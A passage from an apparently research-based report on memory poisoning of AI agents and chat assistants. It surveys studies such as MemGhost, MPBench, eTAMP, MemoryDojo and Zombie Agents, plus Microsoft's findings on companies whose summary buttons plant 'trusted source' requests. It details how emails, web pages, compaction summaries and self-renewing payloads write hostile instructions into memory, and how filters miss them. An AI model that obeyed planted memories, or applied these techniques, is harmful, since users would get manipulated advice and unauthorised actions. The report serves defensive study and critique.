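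The researchers also tested three existing defences. DataSentinel, which screens incoming emails, missed 91.59% of the attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory in 49.07% of cases. AgentDoG, which examines everything the agent did during a task, missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.38% on the Claude-based agent. Most of these percentages are consistent with totals of 107 or 108 cases, and the whole benchmark has 108, so the defence tests probably included cases from MemGhost's training. That would make the defences look worse than they are.

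Another problem is that the researchers' choice of cases inflates the use rate, particularly for GPT-5.4. They started with 200 candidates, placed each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. This makes sense for studying insertion, but it means the results are much better evidence that an email can write to memory than that any given false memory will change the agent's behaviour once it is there.

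The experiments also provide little evidence of how much files that always load help an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0, which has to search for memories, full success in background mode was 85.7%, almost the same as with files. The later question in each case was about the planted memory, so a search was likely to find it. An always-loaded file should help the attacker most when the user asks about something else, which the benchmark doesn't test.

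Zhang and colleagues assume the email gets past spam filters. They promise to report the attack to the affected developers before publication, but describe no fix. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which poisoned outside content leads the agent to disclose private information in later sessions. Here too, the attacker can't query the agent or see its output.

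### Summaries and other write channels in MPBench

An attacker can also reach memory through the summaries an agent writes when its context window fills up or a session ends. Dash and colleagues include this route in MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 hostile test cases. They distinguish four write channels:

- **Direct commands:** the agent obeys an instruction to save something, even if the instruction came from a document.
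- **Standing policy:** the system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction:** the program has a model summarise the session, and the summary enters memory.
- **Procedures:** the agent turns a finished task into a reusable set of steps.

To poison a summary, the attacker repeats a false claim in several wordings so that the summarising model treats it as important. The attacker can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window. On Hermes, memory compaction starts at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text, so one document could be enough. Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock also targeted a summary, but used forged markers instead of repetition.

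The table shows the six attack classes Dash and colleagues tested. "Saved" is a share of all test cases, and "acted on" is a share of the saved ones.

| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: saved | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
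| Claim repeated to influence a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Hostile step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The paper's headline figures, 50.46% for attack success and 41.05% for retrieval success, are averages of the two agents' averages. "Attack success" means only that the content entered memory. These figures describe neither agent well. Multiplying attack success by retrieval success for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

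Dash and colleagues conclude that the more readily an agent writes and reads memory, the greater the risk. Hermes, which does both more readily, did worse in every class. But loading a memory automatically doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. Hermes loaded false facts from memory at the start of every session but acted on them in only 42.12% of cases.

In MemGhost's tests on OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 acted on the false memory in about nine tenths of the cases where it had saved one, compared with an average of 17.40% in MPBench. The selection of cases probably explains some of this difference, and the different models may too. The two papers also disagree about when OpenClaw loads memory. Zhang and colleagues say it loads its core memory files every time, whereas Dash and colleagues say it recalls memory only when the model calls a search tool. They may have used different versions or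 settings, so operators should check which files their own installation loads.

For email, Slack and web browsing, MPBench puts the hostile text next to the user's request and labels it as untrusted outside data. In real use, the text would come back from a tool, perhaps without as clear a warning, so the benchmark may underestimate these attacks. It also tests only one follow-up session, so it can't confirm the researchers' concern that an agent will keep refining a poisoned procedure and build later steps around it.

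### Why injection filters miss false facts

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on the same kinds of attack. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard, did best, detecting 67.67% of the hostile inputs and wrongly flagging 1.00% of the harmless ones. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, detected 38.33% with few false alarms. CommandSans detected 52.33% but flagged 45.00% of the harmless inputs, and DataFilter was worse on both measures.

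The PromptArmor filter detected 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repeated claims, but only 42.50% of false facts, false records and hostile procedures. It could not recognise a made-up network policy as an attack, for example, without information about the real policy, or at least about who is allowed to set one.

Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of the less obvious ones from 18.34% to 46.66%, but its detection of the obvious ones fell slightly, to 48.33%. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell to 61.60% after the researchers adapted it. An input filter can still stop a good share of crude attacks, so it is worth keeping, but these results are a reason to add checks when the agent writes to memory.

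### eTAMP and agents that save everything they see

In MemGhost, the agent has to decide to save something. Some web agents instead save the full record of each task, including the text of every page they visited, and reuse it as an example in similar tasks. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) attack this kind of memory in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*. Their method, eTAMP, only requires the attacker to be able to post text on a website, for example in a product description. If the agent views the page, it saves the attacker's instruction with the rest of the record.

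The instruction stays inactive until the agent visits a different site. Suppose a user asks for a red guitar, and the agent views a shop page with hidden instructions while completing the purchase. When the user later asks for reviews of the guitar on a forum, the agent recalls the shopping record and follows the hidden instructions while using the forum. A rule that restricts the agent to the current task's website doesn't help, because by then the agent has permission to use the forum. In the tests, the attacker wanted the agent to add a product to a purchase or post a five-star review.

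The researchers tested around 280 pairs of tasks on copies of an online shop, a classifieds site and a forum. They compared a plain instruction, a fake system message about restoring the session, and an instruction that applied only if the agent was having trouble with the site. In some tests they caused this trouble by dropping clicks and garbling text.

The highest success rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The first two came from tests with the faulty site. Zou and colleagues report that such conditions raised success by up to eight times and conclude that frustrated agents are easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the instruction in these tests applied only when the site malfunctioned, so an agent that followed it would have acted more often on the faulty site even if it were no easier to manipulate there.

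GPT-5.2 was vulnerable even when the site worked normally. When the poisoned page was on the forum and the later task was on the classifieds site, the fake system message worked in 42.9% of tests under normal conditions, compared with 32.1% for the trouble-based instruction on a faulty site. Across all site pairs, the same message worked on GPT-5-mini in only 2.5% of tests. This supports the paper's claim that more capable models aren't necessarily safer.

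Most of these figures are for agents that saw the poisoned page. When agents browsed freely, they saw it in 58.5% to 77.7% of runs, depending on the model and the instruction. For GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of the plain instruction fell from 19.5% to 13.5%.

Even the lower figure depends on the agent always recalling the poisoned record, because Zou and colleagues paired tasks on similar subjects and put the record directly into the later conversation without running a search. A real agent with hundreds of saved tasks might recall a different one. *MemVenom* treats reliable recall as a separate objective for attacks on web agents, alongside making the recalled memory determine what the agent does.

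## Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memories

Researchers carried out every attack described so far. In February 2026, Microsoft reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* that ordinary businesses were trying something similar on the public to get assistants to recommend them. Microsoft's security researchers call this AI recommendation poisoning.

### A summary button with a second request

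Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The button is a link to the assistant, and the link's address can contain a message. Microsoft lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that accept pre-filled messages of this kind. The attempt to plant a recommendation works as follows:

1. A company puts a summary button on an article. The message in the link asks for a summary and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
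2. A reader clicks the button. The assistant opens in the reader's own account with the company's message already filled in.
3. The assistant summarises the article and may also save the company's claim in its memory.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks for advice on a related subject, and the saved claim may influence the answer.

The company's text reaches the assistant as the user's own message, unlike the documents and web pages in Rehberger's attacks, so a rule like Gemini's for outside content might not apply. A filter can't rely on the wording either, because people sometimes ask an assistant to remember a website they like. The main sign that someone else wrote the request is that it came from a link.

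A reader who hovers over the button can see the full address, including the message, and most assistants let users view their saved memories, so Microsoft overstates slightly when it calls the manipulation invisible. But few people read a long web address before they click, and someone who finds the entry weeks later may not remember the button.

### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipe sites. Microsoft's post gives the number of unique prompts as over 50 in its summary but as 50 in its detailed account. One of the companies was a security vendor.

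Most of the examples Microsoft published name the company's website as a source to cite or rely on in the future. The most aggressive ones contain complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points. Microsoft says that real businesses, not hackers or scammers, were behind every case, although one prompt promoted a domain that users could easily confuse with a well-known website.

These figures cover only the first of the steps an attempt has to get through:

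| Step | Evidence in Microsoft's post |
|---|---|
| A company distributes a link with a memory request | About 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
| A user clicks the link | No count |
| The assistant saves the claim | No count; one example staged with a fictional website |
| The saved claim changes a later answer | No count; hypothetical scenarios |

The only saved memory Microsoft shows is from its own staged example, although it writes that the aggressive examples "injected" marketing copy "directly into AI memory". It acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gives no rates. It also reports that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. This suggests that some of the prompts once worked there, but does not show how many users they affected.

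The number of companies is probably an underestimate, because the buttons are mainly on web pages and a search of email finds only links that someone has sent. Microsoft doesn't report how many links, emails or organisations it examined. Its conclusion that the technique is already widespread is reasonable if it means that dozens of companies in different industries use it, but the figures can't show how likely an ordinary user is to come across such a link.

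Microsoft also published search queries that security teams can run on their own email and Teams messages to find links that open an assistant with a pre-filled message containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A link that only asks for a citation would also match, so analysts would need to read the matches before counting them. The queries would miss requests in other languages unless someone translated the keywords. Customers of a Microsoft service that records clicks can run another query to find users who clicked such links. They could use it to measure the second step in the table, though a click doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything.

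### Ready-made tools for website owners

Microsoft traced the trend to tools that anyone can use. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) presented the method to publishers and companies that were losing visitors from search engines. He named it CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". His website offers the *AI Share Button URL Creator*, which generates the links and the code for the buttons.

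LLMrefs later released *citemet*, a package for programmers, which it advertises as a way to "build brand presence in AI conversation memory". LLMrefs sells a service that tracks how companies rank in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that they can improve their rankings.

Other tools vary in the requests they send to the assistant. AInauten's *AI SUMMARY WIDGET* has a preset called "Cite & Remember" with a request to treat the site as an authoritative reference. The default prompts in Bilmartech's share tool include a request to remember the site as a credible source, so a website owner who keeps the defaults may be sending memory requests without having thought much about them. sureplugins' *SureShare AI* describes a button that requests a summary with the article cited as the source, and doesn't mention memory. A summary button alone therefore doesn't show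 that a company is trying to plant anything in the assistant's memory.

The marketing for these tools is weak evidence that they work. AInauten cites early data that AI share buttons get 45% more clicks than social share buttons, but clicks don't measure whether an assistant remembers the company. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* describes a brand as memorable because it is added to the assistant's conversation history. The same is true of any company a user mentions in a chat, and being in one chat's history is a much weaker result than being in a saved preference that loads in every session.

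The distinction is less clear now that ChatGPT can draw on past chats as well as saved memories. Clicking a button might therefore affect a later answer even if the assistant declines to save the company as a trusted source.

Companies also have reasons to doubt how much they would gain. They have to reach each user's assistant separately, and the button on a company's website mostly reaches people who already read that website. If many companies plant recommendations, one user's assistant could store several trusted sources on the same subject. In MINJA's tests, a second attacker had less success in a store that someone else had already poisoned. Competing recommendations might interfere with each other similarly, although nobody appears to have tested this in chat assistants.

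### When a recommendation counts as poisoning

A planted recommendation can be accurate. A recipe website may be a good source on cooking, and a user could choose to have an assistant remember it. The objection is that the user agreed only to a summary, but the assistant also saved a lasting preference written by the company.

Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who promote websites, made this criticism before Microsoft did. It did not object to a clearly labelled link that only asks for a summary, because the user gets what they expect. But it considered adding a request to remember and cite the website a bad experience for users. A button that openly offered to save the website as a preferred source would avoid the problem, though fewer people might click it.

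Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that repeatedly shows advertisements on a user's device without clear consent. Adware seems a better comparison than the spyware Rehberger demonstrated, since these companies want to be recommended and there is no indication that they want the user's conversations.

The consequences could still be serious. In two hypothetical scenarios from Microsoft, a company signs a contract worth millions with a cloud provider that its assistant had been told to recommend, and a small business fails after an assistant recommends putting its reserves into cryptocurrency. Both depend on someone making a major decision without checking the advice elsewhere. But the real cases included health and finance websites, and slightly biased advice on those subjects could do harm without anyone noticing a pattern.

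Microsoft also says that a harmless promotion could help a more dangerous attacker. Many legitimate websites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has saved the whole website as authoritative may give too much weight to a hostile comment there. Tenable's researchers had already planted instructions for ChatGPT in places such as comment sections, so that part of the attack is realistic. Microsoft reports no test of whether a saved recommendation makes the attack more likely to succeed.

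### How attempts became successful attacks in later accounts

Some secondary accounts overstate Microsoft's evidence. According to OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, over 50 companies were involved. The correct number is 31, and the 50 refers to prompts. The entry also classifies the case as an incident with realised harm because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts and identified the organisations behind them. That proves attempted manipulation, but showing realised harm would require at least evidence that an assistant saved a recommendation and then gave someone worse advice.

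The headline of TechRadar's *If someone can inject instructions or spurious facts into your AI’s memory* states that recommendations "are being 'poisoned' to serve up malicious results". The article's summary more accurately refers to real-world attempts and a risk of costly decisions. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* also describes attempts to steer assistants.

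Some of this confusion comes from Microsoft's wording. The company announces "real-world cases of AI memory poisoning" and warns readers that their assistant "may already be compromised", which they could easily take as a report of successful attacks. Microsoft also sells Copilot and the security products that run its search queries, so it has an interest in describing a serious threat and in appearing to have it under control.

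### Microsoft's mitigations

Microsoft says it protects Copilot and its Azure AI services by filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from external content, monitoring for new attacks and giving users control over saved memories. Against a malicious summary button, filtering and user control seem more relevant than separating content, because the hostile request takes the place of the user's message. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 50 prompts its protections stop.

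Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can view and delete individual memories or turn memory off. Microsoft also advises people to check where a summary button leads, and to consider clearing an assistant's memory after clicking a questionable link. Clearing the whole memory also removes useful preferences, so deleting only the suspicious entry is better if the user can identify it.

Another suggestion is to ask the assistant why it recommends a product and to request references. This may expose a poorly supported recommendation, but it is less reliable as a test for poisoning, since a model can give sensible reasons even when a saved preference influenced its choice.

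Some assistants warn the user before running the request. According to the developers of *Share to AI*, a WordPress plugin for these buttons, Claude may show a security banner when a link contains a pre-filled message, to check that the user wants to run it. This check works without a model judging whether the message is hostile, but the user has to read a message they probably expected to be a simple request for a summary. An assistant's developer could go further and block memory writes triggered by a link unless the user separately approves the item to be saved.

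### How common is hostile use?

The 31 companies show that memory poisoning attempts also happen outside laboratories. There is much less evidence that criminals use the technique. O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), published in IT Pro on 3 November, describes memory poisoning as a technique researchers are warning about. There seems to have been no confirmed case by then of a criminal harming a user by poisoning a chat assistant's memory.

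Attackers have targeted the software that agents use to store memories. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, describes a September compromise of MemOS, an open-source memory framework for agents. The affected packages, which included a plugin for OpenClaw, installed programs that stole developers' credentials and other secrets. Zanki reports the case as theft, not memory poisoning.

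As in Cisco's MemoryTrap, the attackers could run code on the victim's computer, but they took something of immediate value instead of changing the agent's memory. For a criminal who already has this access, poisoning a memory and waiting for the right question may not be worth the effort. Memory poisoning could be more attractive to an attacker who can only send an email or publish a web page and has no easier way to influence the agent.

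Hostile instructions are also becoming a practical problem in the servers and skills that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers Ox Security's study of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool that an agent uses) appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers (programs that give agents access to tools and data) and 26% of flagged agent skills (packages of instructions for particular tasks). None of the flagged skills ran code during installation, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

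These percentages describe components that Ox Security had already identified as suspicious, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are hostile. The published figures also don't list attacks on memory separately. A malicious skill resembles a poisoned procedure because the agent can follow its instructions in many later tasks, but the user installs the skill, while a poisoned procedure enters through the agent's own record of its work.

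The lack of confirmed victims is only moderate evidence that hostile use is rare. A person who gets a biased recommendation may never suspect the assistant's memory, and someone who finds a strange entry may delete it without telling anyone. Laboratory success rates don't measure how common hostile use is, because they cover only attacks that researchers chose to run.

The companies that run assistants are better placed to find out. They could count how many conversations begin with a memory request from a link, how often the assistant saves something as a result, and how often the saved item appears in the context of a later answer. Microsoft's search of email covers the start of this process, but probably only the assistant's operator has records of the later steps.

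## How long one poisoned observation affects later tasks

Most tests of memory poisoning check only one later session. Dash and colleagues gave each agent a single follow-up session, and Zhang and colleagues asked one question related to the planted memory. Their results show that a false memory can outlast the session that produced it, but not whether it still influences the agent ten or fifty tasks later, or whether it ultimately does more harm than an injection that works once and disappears.

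Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to follow a poisoned agent for longer. The attacker adds one payload to one tool result, such as the text of an email, and does nothing more. The agent then does up to 59 more tasks, each in a new session, saving and recalling memories as it normally would.

### The tasks and the measurements

The tasks come from AgentDojo, an older test suite for prompt injection. Its agents work in four simulated domains: office email and files, travel booking, banking, and the messaging service Slack. Yang and colleagues joined 97 of these tasks into sequences, which they call trajectories, and checked that the tasks in each sequence could be completed in order.

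| Collection | Trajectories | Tasks in each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | 93 | 3–35 | Later tasks resemble the poisoned one |
| Mixed domains | 31 | 5–60 | Many later tasks are unrelated to the attack |
| Mixed domains after a chat history | 31 | 5–60 | Memory already holds 38–62 harmless conversations |

These total 155 trajectories, though the last collection reuses the task sequences of the mixed-domain one. Of the 93 one-domain trajectories, 84 have ten tasks or fewer.

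The attacker has one goal per domain, such as getting the agent to send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel or transfer ten dollars to a certain account. Immediate success is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants in the session where it reads the payload, so it measures the effect of a one-off injection. Later-task reach counts a run as affected if the agent does what the attacker wants on at least one task after that session.

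The benchmark covers three memory systems besides A-MEM and Mem0. Graphiti builds a graph of relations. Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, always keeps a small core memory in the context window and searches a larger store. Memora extracts facts but links them to the full record of the session they came from.

Yang and colleagues tested plain payloads and optimised ones. To make the optimised payloads, GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote the text for each memory system and tried it on separate practice tasks. After each failed attack, it received feedback on whether the memory system had lost the payload, a later search had missed it, or the agent had recalled it but ignored it. The researchers kept the version with the highest later-task reach, provided the agent still did its ordinary work about as well as with a reference payload. An attacker copying this method would need to know which memory system the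 victim uses.

### Immediate and later effects

The table shows the one-domain results for GPT-5.6-Luna, with the payload in the first session. All figures are percentages.

| Memory system | Payload | Immediate success | Retrieval | Later-task reach | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Plain | 25.27 | 89.84 | 21.02 | 45.70 |
| A-MEM | Optimised | 19.35 | 93.37 | 44.01 | 70.97 |
| Graphiti | Plain | 23.12 | 33.43 | 7.76 | 24.73 |
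| Graphiti | Optimised | 4.30 | 30.61 | 9.31 | 30.11 |
| Letta | Plain | 24.19 | 64.88 | 15.30 | 16.67 |
| Letta | Optimised | 25.81 | 72.21 | 46.26 | 50.54 |
| Mem0 | Plain | 20.97 | 56.70 | 7.90 | 14.52 |
| Mem0 | Optimised | 9.68 | 71.65 | 21.02 | 39.78 |
| Memora | Plain | 23.12 | 86.18 | 20.38 | 38.71 |
| Memora | Optimised | 24.73 | 92.81 | 29.76 | 66.67 |

With plain payloads, immediate success is higher than later-task reach in all five systems, meaning the agent is more likely to obey the attacker while reading the email than on an average later task. On Letta and Mem0, it is also more likely to obey immediately than to obey at least once across all the later tasks. The argument that durability matters for plain payloads therefore depends on how many tasks follow.

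Optimised payloads reverse this ordering in all five systems. On Letta, retrieval rose only from 64.88% to 72.21%, but the use rate rose from 23.59% to 64.06%, mainly because the agent used the payload more often once it was retrieved. On Graphiti and Mem0, the optimised payloads had less immediate effect than the plain ones, probably because the researchers selected them only for their later effects.

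Graphiti's low retrieval rate seems to come from its design. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti stored the payload word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only extracted relations, none of which contained the instruction. Memora, by contrast, can add a payload to the context even when its search doesn't return it. In another run, the search returned only harmless facts, but one was linked to the poisoned session, and the program added that session's record to the context.

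### How many later tasks it takes

A simple calculation shows when the later harm overtakes the immediate harm. Suppose the agent does what the attacker wants in the first session with probability s and on each later task with average probability r. After n later tasks, the expected number of later successes is n × r. This equals the expected immediate effect when:

n = s / r

For a plain payload on A-MEM, n is 25.27 / 21.02 = 1.2, so the expected harm from memory exceeds that from the first session once the agent has completed two more tasks. For Graphiti, n is 23.12 / 7.76 = 3.0. The next table gives n for the other conditions that Yang and colleagues tested. If n is below 1, an average later task is more likely to go wrong than the session with the payload.

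| Memory system | Plain, one domain | Optimised, one domain | Optimised, inserted midway | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after chat history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Graphiti | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Letta | 1.6 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 | never |
| Mem0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Memora | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Even the highest finite break-even value, 5.0 later tasks for Mem0 after a chat history (12.90 / 2.58), is low for an agent in daily use. That test averaged about 21 later tasks per trajectory, so the total later effect was roughly four times the immediate one. Letta never breaks even after a chat history because its agent did nothing the attacker wanted on any later task.

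The two mixed-domain columns probably make memory look slightly worse than it should. Yang and colleagues tried all four attack goals on every trajectory, always with the payload in the first task. Because that task belongs to one domain, the agent read the payload while working on something unrelated to the goal in three quarters of the runs. This may have lowered immediate success, and therefore the break-even point.

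The calculation also treats every success as equally harmful. That is reasonable for bank transfers, since each one takes another ten dollars, but less so for hotel recommendations, because recommending the same hotel a second time may change nothing.

The harm was also uneven across runs, which the averages don't show. On Letta with a plain payload, about five sixths of the runs had no later effect. The remaining runs averaged about 7.0 affected tasks each, and the average run had only 7.6 later tasks, so an agent on Letta was either unaffected or compromised on nearly every later task. On A-MEM, more runs were affected, but they averaged only about 3.5 affected tasks each. Two users with the same calculated break-even point could therefore have very different outcomes.

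The model matters as much as the memory system. When Yang and colleagues tested the optimised payloads on GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded more often immediately than on later tasks in all five memory systems. With Mem0, the agent obeyed at once in 64.52% of runs but on only 1.97% of later tasks, so it would take about 33 later tasks for the delayed effect to match the immediate one. With Graphiti it would take about 180. A model can therefore be easy to manipulate through an email but fairly hard to manipulate through its memory. Results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash were mixed. The researchers had tuned the payloads for GPT-5.6-Luna. They also changed the memory system's model along with the agent's, so the tests don't show which of the two made the difference.

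### Decline over time and competition from other memories

In the mixed-domain trajectories, Yang and colleagues grouped later tasks by how many sessions had passed since the payload appeared. On A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, later-task reach was lower from the 31st session onwards than in the first ten. On Letta, it stayed at around 15% and retrieval stayed above 50%, probably because Letta loads its core memory in every session.

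Evidence for the longest distances is limited. Only six of the 31 task sequences, those with 40 or more tasks, extend past the 31st later session. MemoryDojo also measures distance in sessions rather than days, and sixty sessions could span a week for a busy coding agent or half a year for a rarely used assistant.

Starting with an empty memory usually helps the attacker. Inserting the optimised payload halfway through the one-domain trajectories cut later-task reach on Letta from 46.26% to 6.65%. At that point an average run had about four tasks left, fewer than the 4.4 needed to break even on Letta. Reach fell by less on A-MEM, from 44.01% to 31.91%, and on Memora, from 29.76% to 23.40%. On Mem0 it rose slightly, from 21.02% to 25.00%.

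A longer history has a larger effect. For the last collection, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 500 messages per run from recorded conversations between a user and an assistant, then ran the same mixed-domain tasks. The table compares the results, in percentages, without and with this history.

| Memory system | Retrieval, without | Retrieval, with | Later-task reach, without | Later-task reach, with | Runs affected, without | Runs affected, with |
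|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 | 37.98 | 8.24 | 4.66 | 46.77 | 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 | 5.32 | 2.73 | 1.54 | 25.00 | 12.90 |
| Letta | 55.66 | 7.94 | 14.29 | 0.00 | 37.90 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 | 19.38 | 6.43 | 2.58 | 32.26 | 21.77 |
| Memora | 74.42 | 44.18 | 8.44 | 5.32 | 60.48 | 45.16 |

The harmless conversations mainly kept the payload from being retrieved. On A-MEM and Memora, the agent obeyed about 12% of the payloads it recalled, with or without those conversations. In the MINJA re-test by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, some of the genuine records also gave the agent correct examples to copy. MemoryDojo's chat histories are about other subjects, such as documentaries to watch, so they can only displace payloads from the search results.

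Letta changed the most, from the longest-lasting effect to none, but it still saved some form of the payload in 95.97% of runs. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories influenced how Letta summarised new information and which of it Letta promoted to core memory. If so, a payload lasts in an always-loaded memory but is hard to insert once that memory holds other things. This would help protect users with long histories, although a text written specifically to get into a full core memory might succeed more often.

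Fifty conversations is a short history. Attacks reached later tasks on four of the five systems. On Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted on only about one in 19 later tasks, but this affected 45.16% of runs.

The payload also had some effect outside the attacker's target domain. On A-MEM, the agent acted on it in 22.34% of later tasks in the target domain and 3.54% of tasks elsewhere. The effect outside the domain was largest on Letta, where the rates were 38.06% and 6.37%, and absent on Graphiti. Outside the target domain, retrieval fell much less than use did. A-MEM recalled the payload in 66.00% of unrelated tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 5.37% of those, compared with 27.26% of the target-domain tasks where it was recalled. An agent booking a hotel may recall a false rule about invoices but have little occasion to follow it.

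### Original records and their copies

A payload can affect later sessions in two ways, which Yang and colleagues call persistence and propagation. In persistence, the agent recalls the record it saved in the poisoned session. In propagation, it recalls a later record that contains the payload, either a new one the agent created or an old one the memory system rewrote.

Suppose a poisoned memory leads an agent to send an email to the attacker. When the session ends, the memory system saves a record of it, including the email. The next search may find the original instruction, the record that the agent followed it, or both. That record looks to the agent like a precedent for following the instruction again.

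The researchers compared the store before and after the poisoned session to identify the original records. They then sorted every later session in which the agent recalled poisoned content. The table shows the percentage of those sessions in each category.

| Memory system | Plain: original only | Plain: copies only | Plain: both | Optimised: original only | Optimised: copies only | Optimised: both |
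|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3 | 8.0 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 13.3 | 49.6 |
| Graphiti | 81.9 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 62.7 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Letta | 77.3 | 1.7 | 21.0 | 46.5 | 0.6 | 52.9 |
| Mem0 | 78.1 | 0.9 | 21.0 | 53.9 | 4.3 | 41.7 |
| Memora | 62.4 | 6.6 | 31.1 | 47.7 | 12.5 | 39.8 |

With an optimised payload on A-MEM, nearly 63% of poisoned recalls included at least one copy. Deleting the original record would not have removed those copies.

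Yang and colleagues suggest that recalling several poisoned records makes the instruction look like an established requirement. Optimised payloads did produce both more copies and higher use rates, which fits this idea. But an agent that obeys more often also creates more records of having obeyed, so obedience increases the number of copies too. Separating the two effects would require deleting the copies and measuring whether the agent obeys less often.

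MemoryDojo may underestimate copying in some real agents. It leaves recalled memories out of the record it saves at the end of each session, so the payload can spread only through what the agent does or writes. An agent that saves its whole context window would copy the recalled payload every time, even if the agent ignored the payload. On the other hand, the judge counts even a fragment of the payload as poisoned content, and some fragments may be harmless.

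### Injections that renew themselves

The copies in MemoryDojo are mostly a side effect of the agent following the attacker's instructions. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the National University of Singapore, designed payloads specifically to keep themselves in memory. They tested web agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first with tasks that led the agent to the attacker's page and then with 20 rounds of unrelated tasks.

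The method depends on the type of memory. Some agents keep a sliding window of recent history and drop the oldest text when it is full. An ordinary injection disappears once enough new text arrives. The self-renewing payload includes an instruction to revisit the attacker's page before doing anything else. Each visit adds a fresh copy to the window, so the attack continues after the old copy is dropped. In the tests, ordinary injections vanished from the window, but the self-renewing payload remained after every round.

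An agent that searches its memory may not retrieve the payload if later requests are unrelated to it. The attacker therefore places the instruction inside sentences on many subjects, so that at least one version is similar to whatever the user asks next. The store ended up with about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent recalled 50 records, about 23 were malicious.

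Yang, He and colleagues conclude that a single exposure can permanently compromise an agent, but their main experiments used more than one. Agents with a sliding window went through three rounds of baited tasks, and agents with a searchable store went through 300. Since 300 exposures produced 240 copies, most or all of the copies could have come directly from repeated visits during the first phase. The result is good evidence that a heavily polluted store stays dangerous, but weaker evidence that one visit would lead to that much pollution. Two case studies, of a medical assistant and a shopping agent, assume a single exposure, but the paper reports no success rates for them.

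Unlike MemoryDojo's attack, the attack on the sliding window also requires the attacker to keep the hostile page online and the agent to keep visiting it. If the page goes down or the operator blocks its address, the payload stops renewing itself and should disappear like any other old text. The repeated visits leave a pattern in the agent's network traffic.

Summarising reduced the attack's success. When the agent saved its raw history, it carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later rounds, compared with about 12% when it saved written reflections on its work and between about 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. This is a large improvement, although some hostile commands still survive as permanent rules, which is why the paper argues that summarising is no real defence. The attack also wasn't designed to survive summarising. Its success might fall much less if an attacker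 combined it with MemPoison's method, which was designed to survive it.

### How agents' own mistakes spread

An agent can also fill its memory with bad records without any attacker. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a tendency called experience-following, in which an agent's output on a new task resembles its stored output from a similar task. This tendency makes memory useful, but it also leads the agent to repeat a stored mistake and save the result as another example, which the paper calls error propagation. A stored solution that was correct for its own task can also mislead the agent on the next one, which the paper calls misaligned experience replay. In tests on three agents, adding and deleting records more selectively raised performance by an average of ten percentage points over the baseline policies.

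Mistakes can return even after someone deletes them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this could happen in agents that turn their experience into general rules:

1. The agent draws a faulty rule from past work and saves it.
2. It follows the rule on a new task, and the record of that task now contains the mistake.
3. Someone deletes the rule.
4. The agent looks through its records for lessons, finds the mistaken actions and writes the same rule again.

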